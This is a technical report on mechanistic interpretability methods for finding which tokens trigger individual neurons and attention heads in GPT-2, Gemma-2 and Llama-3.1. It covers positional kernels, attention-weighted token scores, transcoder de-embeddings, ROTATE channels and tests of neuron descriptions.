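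*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* gives a second grouping of heads, based on their positional kernels and content factors. It calls a head contextual if its kernel decays over about 50 tokens and its content factors depend little on the current token. Such a head roughly averages over the recent text. The table shows both groupings alongside Kamoda and colleagues' AUROC.

| Head | AUROC | Group from token rankings | Group from kernel and content | Kernel |
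|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | Context | Contextual | Slow decay |
| 1 | 0.40 | Same token | Duplicate token | Slow decay |
| 2 | 0.55 | Context | Contextual | Slow decay |
| 3 | 0.63 | Word completion | Detokenization | Local |
| 4 | 0.69 | Word completion | Detokenization | Local |
| 5 | 0.29 | Same token | Duplicate token | Near uniform |
| 6 | 0.79 | Word completion | Contextual | Slow decay |
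| 7 | 0.88 | Word completion | Detokenization | Local |
| 8 | 0.44 | Context | Contextual | Slow decay |
| 9 | 0.40 | Unclear | Contextual | Slow decay |
| 10 | 0.62 | Same token | Contextual | Slow decay |
| 11 | 0.81 | Perhaps context | Uncertain | Near uniform |

Heads 3, 4 and 7 are the clearest word-completion heads. Their rankings contain the missing pieces of words, and their local kernels concentrate on the positions where those pieces occur. Their AUROCs are all above 0.6, though head 0 has a higher AUROC than heads 3 and 4. The reverse-engineering analyst found that the three heads overlap a good deal but cover different parts of the vocabulary.

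Head 6 has similar token preferences but a much wider kernel. According to the reverse-engineering analysis, it mainly handles foreign and invented names and programming syntax. The analyst suggests it needs a shallower slope because related pieces of code, such as a pair of brackets, can be far apart. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* instead stresses that the head averages over many tokens and favours keywords. Both descriptions could be right, since the first is about which tokens score highest for a given query and the second is about how the head spreads its attention on ordinary text.

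The two groupings agree on heads 1 and 5 and partly on head 10. Head 1 favours recent copies. Head 5 attends to copies almost anywhere in the text, and the reverse-engineering analyst found that it prefers the earliest ones. Head 10 also matches identical tokens but spreads its attention fairly evenly when there is no copy. For personal pronouns, it ranks possible referents above other uses of the same pronoun. It can also complete phrases. For " chloride", its second- and third-ranked tokens are " potassium" and " sodium".

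Heads 0, 2 and 8 give high scores to words from the same subject area as the current token. The analyst found sport and programming prominent in head 0, fiction and geography in head 2, and cars and drugs in head 8. For example, " Aber" can begin "Abercrombie" (a shop) or "Aberforth" (a wizard in the Harry Potter books), and head 2 gives high scores to words that help distinguish the two. Related words often occur next to each other, which could explain why head 0 has a high AUROC without being a word-completion head.

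On average, head 9 ranks the current token 49,125th out of 50,257 in that token's own list, which is nearly the opposite of matching identical tokens. It gives the highest scores to tokens moderately related to the current one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If the current token is a place in the US, for example, the head may favour places outside it. The analyst guesses that this shows how broad a text's subject is, since a text that mentions both Winnipeg and Tunis is probably not local news.

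The AUROC and the reverse-engineering analysis differ most on head 11. Its AUROC is the second highest, which would make it a strong detokenization head, but the analyst found less structure in it than in any other head and tentatively linked it to games, fiction and technology. Its kernel is also nearly uniform, so a matching token 500 positions back has almost the same advantage as an adjacent one. This makes the head poorly suited to joining adjacent pieces. The AUROC uses only the token–token term, so it doesn't account for the kernel or for the bias–token term, which in this head tends to cancel the token–token term's general preferences. I would therefore not count head 11 as a word-completion head on the AUROC alone.

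*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides a check that doesn't rely on token rankings. It labels heads by the learned features most strongly tied to their outputs. Nine of head 5's top ten features identify it as a duplicate-token head, which agrees with both groupings. Head 9's features track long-range context, such as headlines and sequential lists, which fits its wide kernel and the guess about scope. Head 1's top six features are all variants of "of". A head that matches identical tokens would often find an earlier "of", but the label "same token" wouldn't have been enough to predict that word.

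### Attending one position back

Many heads attend mostly to the token just before the current one. An informal study of these previous-token heads measured GPT-2 small's average attention at each distance. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token received more attention on average than the token at any other distance, including the current token.

Position embeddings can produce this behaviour because much of the position table is a wave with a period of 512. A step along the text then corresponds to the same small rotation everywhere. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* suggests that this lets a head shift its attention by a few positions with one transformation for the whole text. The obvious design would be a score that peaks one step back from the current position $i$:

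$$S_j = A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(j-i+1)}{512}\right).$$

The peak is far too flat, though. The score two steps back is lower by only $0.000075A$, so $A$ would have to be about 13,000 to produce a difference of 1 going into the softmax. Shifting the wave by a quarter of its period works much better:

$$S_j = A\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(j-i)}{512}\right).$$

Now the current position is on the steepest part of the wave, where the score rises by about $0.012A$ per step, so neighbouring positions differ by 1 when $A$ is about 81. The score keeps rising after the current position, but heads in GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so the current token scores highest. To move the peak one step back, the head also has to lower the current token's score.

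The study found this combination in head 2 of layer 2 and head 3 of layer 3, among others. Their scores rise toward the current position and then drop sharply at it, because the heads give lower scores to tokens that match the current one. As this predicts, the heads fail in practice when the same token appears twice in a row, lowering the previous token's score along with the current one's.

These heads rely on position vectors that earlier attention layers have altered, rather than on the position table directly. They still attended to the previous token when the analyst replaced the rows of $W_{pos}$ with averages over groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. In the first layer, the same change mattered for heads 4 and 7 but made little difference to most others. To measure the altered vectors, the analyst filled the context window with a single repeated token,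 recorded the residual stream at each position and subtracted the mean. The resulting vectors formed another helix in nearly the same three dimensions, but with clearly different coordinates. Averaging these vectors over groups of positions just before layer 2 badly disrupted the layer-2 head.

For such a head, multiplying $W_{pos}$ by its read direction gives the wrong curve, so an analyst should use the measured vectors instead. Even these aren't enough for head 11 of layer 4, which gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Averaging the position vectors just before that layer hardly affected the head. The study concluded that the head combines signals that the earlier, less precise heads have written into the stream.

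### Competing tokens and the head's output

No ranking can show how much attention a token will receive, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens present. Suppose that, after the division by 8, " sap" scores 3 points higher than the other tokens, which all score the same. It gets 67% of the attention when there are ten other tokens, but only about 4% when there are 500. The positional kernel reduces this problem for local heads, since distant tokens add little to the sum, but the result then depends heavily on the few nearby tokens.

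For heads with wide kernels, the sum is more predictable because it averages over many tokens. Gibson found that it stays fairly stable within a text and often between texts. It varies most in heads 0, 6 and 8, which respond to how many common function words the text contains, so code can give unusual values. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* also reports that an end-of-text marker at the start receives a large share of the wide-kernel heads' attention over roughly the first 50 tokens.

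A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when no token matches. A low-ranking token may receive most of the attention because the other available tokens rank even lower. A neuron's activation, by contrast, stays close to zero if no token in its list is present.

The ranking also doesn't measure what the head adds to the residual stream. The first token is an attention sink for many heads, but Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium that the value vector of a start marker was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends almost entirely to that marker therefore adds very little that depends on the text.

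## Tracing triggers that arrive through earlier components

A neuron's word-embedding kernel measures only its response to the token at the current position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and in later layers most of a neuron's input comes from other components. An analyst can score the vocabulary for these indirect inputs by first multiplying the neuron's read direction by the weights of the component in between.

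For an attention head, this takes two matrix multiplications. Let $W_V$ be the head's value matrix, with 768 rows and 64 columns and with LayerNorm folded in, and let $W_O$ be its output matrix, with 64 rows and 768 columns. If the head gives position $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_j$, the stream $x_j$ at that position adds

$$\alpha_j\,\frac{w_h\cdot x_j}{s_j}, \qquad w_h = W_V W_O\,w$$

to the numerator of the neuron's pre-activation, apart from a constant that comes from the value bias. The vector $w_h$ is a new read direction, and $W_E w_h$ scores every token by what it would do to the neuron if the head attended to it. A token can top this list and still have no effect because the head never attends to it, so a useful ranking has to include the attention weights as well.

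### Scoring the surrounding text

Gibson does this for the six contextual heads of the first layer at once (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10). The obstacle is the denominator of their attention weights, $D = \sum_k \mathrm{pos}_k\,c_k$, which depends on every token in the text. If the surrounding tokens were independent draws from one distribution, its variance would be

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(c)\sum_k \mathrm{pos}_k^2.$$

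For a kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens, the sum is 1/50, so $D$ varies only about a seventh as much as a single content factor. Tokens in real text are not independent, but the denominators are stable enough in practice for Gibson to treat them as constants.

The procedure starts by fixing the current token as " the" and its position as 512, the middle of the context window. This determines each head's query and therefore the content factor of every vocabulary token. Gibson then takes a single "calibration text" with an ordinary share of function words and computes each head's denominator $D_h$ on it. Finally, each token $t$ goes through the value and output weights to the neuron, as if it stood at position 512 too. Writing $x_t = W_E[t] + W_{pos}[512]$ and $s_t$ for its LayerNorm scale, the token's score is

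$$k(t) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{h}\frac{c_h(t)}{D_h}\cdot\frac{w_h\cdot x_t}{s_t},$$

where $s$ is a typical scale in front of the MLP when the current token is " the". In code:

```
# neuron with prepared direction w; current token " the" at position 512
x = (W_E + W_pos[512]) / s_tok              # one row and one scale per token
k = zeros(50257)
for h in [0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10]:
    c  = exp(x @ (W_K[h] @ q[h]) / 8)        # content factors
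    D  = sum(pos[h] * c[calibration_tokens]) # last token replaced by " the"
    k += c / D * (x @ (W_V[h] @ (W_O[h] @ w))) / s_mlp
```

The six heads' kernels are similar enough that Gibson replaces them with their median. Their combined contribution to the pre-activation is then approximately

$$\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_j\,k(x_j),$$

a weighted average of the scores of the surrounding tokens (here $x_j$ stands for the token at position $j$). A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that one occurrence adds 5. With a kernel that decays over about 50 tokens, even the most recent token has a weight of only about 0.02 and adds about 0.1. It takes many such tokens to activate the neuron.

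To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson kept those whose 20th-largest score by absolute value exceeded 5. This left hundreds of neurons. Most of their lists have a recognisable subject, such as astronomy ("Jupiter", "telescope", "galaxies"), biology, role-playing games, or police reports. Others consist of glitch tokens.

The published catalogue doesn't show how often the lists make sense, because Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, write the labels and told it to leave out neurons whose lists were offensive or dominated by glitch tokens. Some entries also recur suspiciously. The fragment "twe", for example, is among the top tokens of neurons labelled as Java programming, 3D graphics, computer science and music production. This may be because the content factor multiplies a token's score for every neuron, so a token that draws a lot of attention gets extreme scores for many unrelated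 neurons. Dividing each score by the token's average absolute score across all neurons would bring the more specific tokens to the top.

### Neuron 704 and the bottom of the list

Neuron 704's highest-scoring tokens include "UK", "London", "Labour", "centre", "colour", "programme" and "whilst". From these alone, one might conclude that British subjects trigger the neuron. The catalogue entry shows only the top tokens, and its label is "UK Culture and Governance".

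The lowest-scoring tokens suggest a different description. They include "program", "color", "center", "defense", "neighborhood", "gotten" and "folks", along with "Texas", "Seattle" and "baseball". Many are the American counterparts of words at the top. Gibson concludes that the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English, on which it activates, from American English.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions for an American newspaper's article about London. In an invented example, the last 50 tokens include three that score 8, such as "London" and "BBC", and five American spellings that score −7. If each token has a weight of 0.02, these eight contribute 0.02 × (24 − 35) = −0.22. A British article with the same three names and four British spellings that score 8 each would contribute 1.12. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would expect both contributions to be positive.

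The lowest-ranked tokens matter more here than in an ordinary word-embedding kernel. In a weighted average, a low score cancels high scores from elsewhere in the text, whereas a token with a very low response at a single position leaves a neuron inactive, much as a neutral token would. In a prompt to DeepSeek-R1, Gibson compares this to naive Bayes, a classification method that adds up a fixed amount of evidence for each word regardless of word order.

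Tokens in the middle of the list matter for the same reason. If 43 ordinary tokens out of 50 each scored −0.3, they would contribute about −0.26, more than the names and spellings in the American article. An analyst should therefore compute the average score over running text and add it to the bias before judging how much British spelling it takes to activate the neuron.

The list also contains fragments such as "recogn", "emphas", "organis" and "analys", some of which make sense as pieces of British spellings. "Analys" is near the top and "analy" near the bottom, which fits "analyse" and "analyze". But "recogn" is weaker evidence than "colour", because it is also the top token of neuron 198, which is labelled as law enforcement. Gibson reports that neuron 300, which has the same printed list as neuron 704, also activates on British English.

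### Where the approximation breaks

Gibson checked the method by putting " the" at each position of a text in turn, running the model, and measuring what the six heads contributed to the neuron. Over 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the estimated and true contributions was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would by itself leave about 10% unexplained, so part of the error is probably a constant offset or a wrong scale, which would be easy to correct.

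Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so its description could not have come from that text. But the high correlation covers only the six heads' share of the neuron's input, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts the neuron's activation. The current token, the position and the other six heads also contribute. Heads 3, 4 and 7, which mostly attend to the last few tokens, could supply a trigger that is missing from the list, such as the first half of a split word.

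Several assumptions can fail in predictable ways:

- The share of function words may be unusual. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious text, the method consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible. Gibson suggests choosing a calibration text from the domain of interest, for instance a program when studying code.
- The current token may not behave like " the". Head 10 favours copies of the current token, so its content factors change when the current token is a rare noun that has occurred before.
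- The current position may be early in the text, when the kernel covers few tokens and the denominator has little to average over.
- A few tokens may dominate. The approximate attention pattern typically misplaces about 5% of the attention, which can change a head's contribution by up to 5% of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions any token in the text could make. This is small for a neuron that adds up weak evidence, but it could be large for one that depends on a single word.

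The method also requires the surrounding tokens to contribute independently. That holds for these six heads because each score depends on only one token. A later neuron might respond to "bank" only when "river" also occurs nearby, and a single list of token scores can't describe that.

### Direct paths and products of weights

In later layers, the input has many more terms. Let $o_h$ be the output of an earlier head, $g_m$ the activation of an earlier neuron and $u_m$ that neuron's output weights. A later neuron's pre-activation is

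$$z = \frac{1}{s}\Big[w\cdot W_E[t] + w\cdot W_{pos}[i] + \sum_h w\cdot o_h + \sum_m g_m\,(w\cdot u_m) + w\cdot\beta\Big] + b,$$

where $\beta$ is the sum of the earlier layers' output biases. For a neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the sums run over 84 heads and 18,432 neurons. The ordinary word-embedding kernel still gives the first term exactly. This is the token's direct path, on which its embedding reaches the neuron without passing through any other component.

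The products $w\cdot u_m$ don't depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues call such products of earlier output weights and later input weights virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between components, even many layers apart. They also showed how to expand a whole model without MLPs into a sum of paths, leaving out LayerNorm and biases. GELU prevents the same expansion in GPT-2 because a neuron's output is not proportional to its input. An analyst can calculate how strongly an earlier neuron would affect a later one, but $g_m$ still depends on what activates the earlier neuron.

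This suggests a two-step ranking. The analyst first sorts the earlier neurons by $w\cdot u_m$, multiplied by a typical activation to keep rarely active neurons from filling the list, and then looks up the token lists of the strongest first-layer neurons. Tokens that activate a first-layer neuron push the later neuron up if $w\cdot u_m$ is positive and down if it is negative.

A token's direct response can overstate its effect on a neuron when another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which may mean they delete information from the residual stream. Suppose a token has a direct response of 3 for a neuron in layer 6, and a first-layer neuron that activates on this token contributes −2.8 to the same neuron. The token is at the top of the direct list, but the two contributions add up to only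 0.2.

### Adding the first MLP's output

Much of this cancellation and reinforcement happens in the first MLP, whose response depends largely on the current token. An analyst can include it by giving each token an extended embedding,

$$\tilde{E}[t] = W_E[t] + \mathrm{MLP}_0\big(W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i_0] + \bar a\big),$$

and ranking the vocabulary by $\tilde{E}[t]\cdot w$. Here $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ includes the LayerNorm in front of it, $i_0$ is an ordinary position such as 500, and $\bar a$ is the first attention layer's average output over a corpus. Computing all 50,257 extended embeddings takes about 240 billion multiplications, and the table then serves every neuron in the later layers.

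In an invented three-dimensional example, a later neuron has the read direction (0, 0, 1) and the embedding of "Monday" is (1, 0, 0), so the neuron's direct response to "Monday" is 0. A first-layer neuron that responds to weekdays has an activation of 2 on "Monday" and the output weights (0, 0, 1.5), so it adds (0, 0, 3) to the embedding. The extended embedding is then (1, 0, 3), and the later neuron's response is 3. A ranking by direct response would miss "Monday", although the token triggers the later neuron whenever nothing else interferes.

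The extended embedding depends on an assumed context, unlike the plain one. The first MLP's neurons also receive attention output, so the context-sensitive ones would contribute differently in British and American text. To see how much this matters, an analyst can recompute the table with attention outputs from several real sentences instead of the average, and keep the tokens that stay near the top. The extended embeddings also vary in length, so their ranking needs the same correction for LayerNorm's scale as the plain one. There seem to be no published comparisons of the two rankings, so it is unclear how many layers deep the extended embedding remains an improvement.

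### De-embedding transcoder features

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) also follow tokens through the first MLP, but they first replace each MLP they study with a transcoder, a wider network with one hidden layer. They train it to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few hidden units active at a time. Each hidden unit, or feature, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which correspond to a neuron's input and output weights.

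Dunefsky and colleagues define the de-embedding of a feature as the dot products of its encoder vector with every token embedding. In this report's terms, it is the feature's word-embedding kernel without a correction for LayerNorm's scale. For one feature of the first MLP in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they conclude that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. A similar list for one of the MLP's original neurons might be harder to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated subjects.

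For features in later layers, they multiply an earlier feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This is the same product as for neurons, but far fewer terms are active. To include attention heads, they carry the encoder vector back through the head's value and output weights, as with $w_h$ above, and take the attention weights from a run of the model.

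Their case studies take this further than a single token list. They picked features at random from the ninth layer and tried to work out what each responded to, using only the weights and activations on prompts whose tokens were hidden.

For feature 355, the strongest contributions from the current token came through first-layer features whose de-embeddings listed semicolons. The contributing feature one position back listed years such as "1973" and "1971" first. The contributing feature two positions back was in the seventh layer, and its strongest connections from the first layer came from two features, one that listed Eastern European surnames first and one that listed English surnames first. An opening bracket contributed from six positions back. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside academic citations. The passages that activated it most confirmed this,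 and included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Ranking tokens directly against this feature's encoder vector could at best have found the semicolon, because the surname, the year and the bracket arrive through attention. However, the study didn't work from weights alone. First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones reveals much of the hidden text. Dunefsky and colleagues recognised this problem and did six case studies without this information.

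They also traced a longer path using prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model has to continue with a later year. The path runs from a token to a first-layer feature, then through head 1 of layer 9 to features in layer 10. Ranking tokens using the weights alone put two-digit numbers near the top, even though they make up only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens. For each of the three layer-10 features that varied most across these prompts, the highest-scoring starting years were those where the feature makes later years more likely and earlier years less likely.

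A transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, and in this task the model performed worse with the transcoder than with its original layer 10 MLP (counting from 0). The rankings describe the model with the transcoder, so a trigger found this way still needs to be checked in GPT-2 itself.

### Matching neurons to earlier outputs

Knittel and colleagues extended their search beyond token embeddings by also comparing a neuron's input weights with the output weights of earlier neurons and the 64 output vectors of each earlier attention head. As before, they added up the best matches with equal coefficients. In the middle layers, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the input weights for 30% to 50% of neurons. Most of these sums used no more than 40 vectors.

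A few matches were nearly perfect. Neuron 2537 in layer 1 matched a combination of the output weights of two first-layer neurons, 2977 and 1993, with their signs reversed (cosine 0.91). It is most active when those two are inactive, so its trigger is the absence of whatever activates them, and an analyst would need to look at their token lists rather than its own.

In another example, two first-layer neurons each respond to a set of tokens, and neuron 1321 in layer 7 seems to respond to either set. Its output weights match the embedding of "to" and the input weights of a neuron in the last layer. When Knittel and colleagues set the output of neuron 1321 to zero, the score of "to" fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". This is better evidence than the cosine similarity because it shows that the model uses the connection and that the neuron promotes "to" only in some contexts.

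The overall result is weaker than these examples. A cosine of 0.3 means that the sum accounts for only 9% of the squared length of the input weights. In an idealised vocabulary of random embeddings, the best six tokens would already match a random direction this well. At least half of the middle-layer neurons fell short of this, so the idealised baseline is too high for their procedure. This could be because they looked up the most similar neurons for each candidate vector, so a neuron may never have received some of its own best matches. The lack of a control with random directions therefore matters here too.

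### Tokens read and tokens predicted

Suppose " Paris" is the top token for a neuron in layer 11. This means the neuron's read direction points toward the embedding of " Paris", but the residual stream can contain this direction for at least three reasons. The current token may be " Paris", an attention head may have copied " Paris" from earlier in the text, or the model may be about to predict " Paris", as it might after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

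GPT-2 cannot keep the first and last cases apart by using different directions, because it uses the same embedding table for input and output.

The balance between the current token and the prediction shifts with depth. At the start, the stream contains the embedding of the current token and no prediction. If nothing changed it, the model would usually predict the current token again. Knittel and colleagues point out that the layers must therefore add enough to far outweigh the original embedding. They also found that the output bias of the last attention layer is much larger than those of other attention layers, and suggest that it helps remove what is left of the current token. By the last layer, a strong component along a token's embedding is more likely to represent a prediction than the current token.

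Knittel and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that last-layer neurons strengthen or weaken these predictions. If so, a neuron whose top-ranked tokens are "Monday" and "Tuesday" may be active after "The meeting is on" and inactive on "Monday" itself.

The ranked list can't show whether a neuron responds to " Paris" as the current token or as the predicted next token. To find out, the analyst can compare the neuron's average activation at positions where the current token is " Paris" with its average at positions where the model gives " Paris" a high probability of coming next, leaving out positions that fit both groups. Probability is a better criterion than the actual next token because the model can predict " Paris" when a different token follows. In the middle layers, where both kinds of information may be present, a neuron could respond to both.

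Extended embeddings don't remove the ambiguity. The first MLP also writes directions that promote likely next tokens, so $\tilde{E}$[" Barack"] may already point partly toward " Obama". A late neuron that responds to a prediction of " Obama" could then have " Barack" in its extended list. That entry would correctly describe the neuron's trigger but would not show the intermediate prediction of " Obama".

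### Splitting one neuron into several lists

Even with the right embeddings, one list may mix several triggers. Avrahamy and colleagues designed ROTATE to separate these triggers by splitting the weights into directions, which they call vocabulary channels.

The algorithm starts from a random vector $h$ and uses it to reflect the weight vector $w$:

$$v = w\left(I - \frac{2\,hh^{\top}}{|h|^2}\right).$$

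A reflection keeps the length of $w$, and a suitable $h$ can turn $w$ into any other vector of that length, so adjusting $h$ amounts to searching over all directions. ROTATE scores the vocabulary against $v$ and adjusts $h$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{kurtosis}\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

The cosine keeps $v$ close to the neuron's weights. Without it, the search could settle on any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between kurtosis and the cosine.

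When the search converges, ROTATE stores the direction as a channel and masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. It then starts again from the original $w$ and a new random $h$. Without masking, repeated searches kept finding similar directions. The standard setting is 50 rounds per weight vector.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on the input side by having a language model describe each one and write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the fitting sentences (a one-sided t-test at the 5% level). In a second test, another language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five candidates, four of them from other neurons. The table gives the results, along with the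 range across two sparse autoencoder baselines.

| Model and layer | Channels that pass | Sparse autoencoders | Random | Correct description chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 33–34% | 17% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 35–37% | 24% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 45–49% | 25% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 41–46% | 20% | 49% |

ROTATE beats the baselines everywhere, but more than half of its channels in Gemma fail the sentence test. A simpler method repeatedly masks the raw weights' top tokens, and only 10% of its lists passed on a sample of 20 Gemma neurons. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, well above the 5% expected from an unbiased test, so the fitting sentences probably also differ from the neutral ones in other ways, such as being more specific.

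In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the raw list, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that the raw list misses. A median rank so close to the middle also means that many of these tokens get only an average response from the neuron's actual weights, so their embeddings alone wouldn't activate it. If such a channel describes a real trigger, the trigger must reach the neuron through what earlier layers have added to the stream.

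In a further test, removing a channel from the weights reduced the neuron's activation to nearly zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on others. But each text was assigned to the channel with the largest dot product with the neuron's input, so removing that channel subtracts a large part of the input almost by construction. The sentence test is therefore stronger evidence that the descriptions are right.

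### Neuron 9005 in Gemma-2

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B shows what several lists can add. Gemma's neurons have two vectors of input weights, unlike GPT-2's. The gate weights mostly determine whether the neuron is active, and the other input weights determine whether its activation is positive or negative:

$$\text{activation} = \sigma(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x).$$

ROTATE splits each vector into channels separately. One gate channel has "until" and "Until" as its top tokens, and another has "negative" and "Negative". One channel of $w_{in}$ has "negative" and "positive", and another has "until". On text about signs and comparisons, such as a passage explaining that $x - y$ equals $x + (-y)$, both factors are positive, so the activation is too. On phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", the gate factor is positive but the $w_{in}$ factor is negative, and the activation is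 −4.53. A single ranked list could contain both "until" and "negative" without showing that they drive the activation in opposite directions.

Avrahamy and colleagues report the sentence test for four of the neuron's gate channels, including those for time markers, negation, and user-interface programming. For each channel, the 40 fitting sentences produced significantly higher peak activations than the 40 neutral ones. But they chose these four from the channels that passed, so the example doesn't show how many of the neuron's 50 gate channels failed.

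GPT-2's neurons have only one vector of input weights, which makes them simpler to split. Avrahamy and colleagues say that ROTATE also works for MLPs of this kind, but they report no results for GPT-2. They also say that it can't find triggers outside the vocabulary, such as position, so the position curve is still necessary for GPT-2's positional neurons.

### Separate input and output tables

Gemma-2, like GPT-2, uses one embedding table for both input and output, but Llama-3.1-8B has two. In Llama, we can score a neuron against the input table to find which tokens it would respond to as input, and against the output table to find which predictions it would respond to. If " Paris" scores high on only one list, that suggests whether the neuron responds to it as an input or as a prediction. GPT-2's single table can't provide this evidence.

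ROTATE uses the output table even for input weights. For Llama, Avrahamy and colleagues therefore focused on layers 18 and 22 of 32, where the stream already lines up well with the output table. A test of earlier layers gave lower pass rates, about 50% in layers 4 and 8 against 71% in layer 18. Using the wrong table may be part of the reason, since an early layer should still contain mostly input embeddings. Early neurons may also be harder to describe in terms of tokens. Repeating the test in layer 4 with the input table would help decide between these explanations.

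## Testing a description against the neuron's activity

A ranked list becomes a description when someone gives it a label, such as "verbs of speaking" for neuron 186 of the first layer. That label is too loose to test. It leaves open whether "whispered" counts, whether the neuron should respond at position 3 as well as at position 800, and how strong the response should be. An analyst can settle these questions in advance with a more exact claim, such as this invented one:

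> Between positions 100 and 1,000, neuron 186's pre-activation is above zero, typically between 1 and 3, on at least 80% of occurrences of " said", " remarked", " commented" and " complained". It is above zero on fewer than 1% of other tokens.

The claim specifies the tokens (including the leading space), the position range, the sign and the expected strength. It also limits how active the neuron can be on other tokens, because a neuron that is active everywhere would otherwise pass. It is best to write the claim before looking at any activations, since it's tempting to adjust the limits afterwards. The analyst can make the claim stricter by also predicting how the neuron will respond to a few near misses, such as " wrote" and " thought".

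The tests below start with the cheapest.

### Trying each token in a fixed context

The analyst takes an ordinary passage of about 200 tokens, puts each vocabulary entry in turn at the last position $i$, and records the neuron's pre-activation. GPT-2's heads can't attend to later tokens, so the model needs to process the earlier tokens only once. For a first-layer neuron, it can also stop after the first MLP. The analyst then predicts each pre-activation from the pre-activation formula, using an average attention output and the token's approximate scale, and correlates the predictions with the recorded values.

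With the exact scale and attention output, the two would agree perfectly, so the correlation shows how much error the approximations introduce. One easily missed source of error is that the attention output changes with the current token even when the passage stays the same, because the token determines the query and the heads also attend to the token itself. Heads 1 and 5, which match identical tokens, can therefore add further information about the current token to the residual stream. A token with a modest embedding response might activate the neuron this way.

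A high correlation isn't enough to confirm a description, because the predictions can still be wrong about which tokens activate the neuron. Suppose the predictions for four tokens are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the actual values are 1, 0, −1 and −2. The correlation is perfect, but the analyst predicted that three tokens would activate the neuron and only one does. Plotting the values and counting how often the predicted sign is right helps catch such errors.

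Repeating the test in about ten passages shows how much context affects the neuron's activation. If the activation on " said" is always between 1.2 and 1.8, a token list may be a good description. If it ranges from −1 to 3, the list can only be part of a good description.

### Splitting the pre-activation on real text

On real text, the analyst can save the attention output and the exact scale at each position, which gives the exact token, position and attention terms of the pre-activation $z$. Call these $T$, $P$ and $A$, each already divided by the scale. To see which term varies with the neuron's activity, one can split the variance of $z$ into three parts:

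$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathrm{Cov}(T,z) + \mathrm{Cov}(P,z) + \mathrm{Cov}(A,z).$$

Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ gives three shares that add up to 1. A share is negative if its term tends to offset the others. The bias has no share because it never changes. Even a large position term can have a share near zero if it hardly varies over the text.

An invented example shows why one set of shares may not be enough:

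| Occurrence | Token | Position | Attention | Bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " said" in a news report | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| " said" in a contract ("the said property") | 2.5 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| " table" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

Over the three rows, the token's share is 69% and attention's is 31%, but attention accounts for the whole difference between the two uses of " said". The analyst should therefore calculate the shares twice, over all text and over only the listed tokens. If attention's share is large in the second calculation, the description needs a condition on the context.

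The attention term also splits into one part per head. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this for late neurons that promote a particular next token. They took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights and called a head active if the result was more than two standard deviations above the mean. In GPT-2 Large, one head was active for the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

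GPT-4 described when each head was active, then predicted the head's activity on ten new prompts from the description alone. The mean score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The split reliably identifies which head contributes, but describing what makes the head contribute is much harder.

### Comparing the list with activating passages

Next, the analyst runs the model over a corpus, collects the positions where the neuron is most active, and counts how many of the tokens at those positions are on the list. This comparison favours lists that are too long, since a list of half the vocabulary would cover most activating positions.

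*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, but half the animals in the example don't activate it. The label "dog" is too narrow, because every dog activates the neuron but the cat does too.

The comparison therefore has to go both ways. Recall is the share of activating positions whose token is on the list, and precision is the share of the listed tokens' occurrences that activate the neuron. The F1 score combines them:

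$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\cdot\,\text{precision}\,\cdot\,\text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

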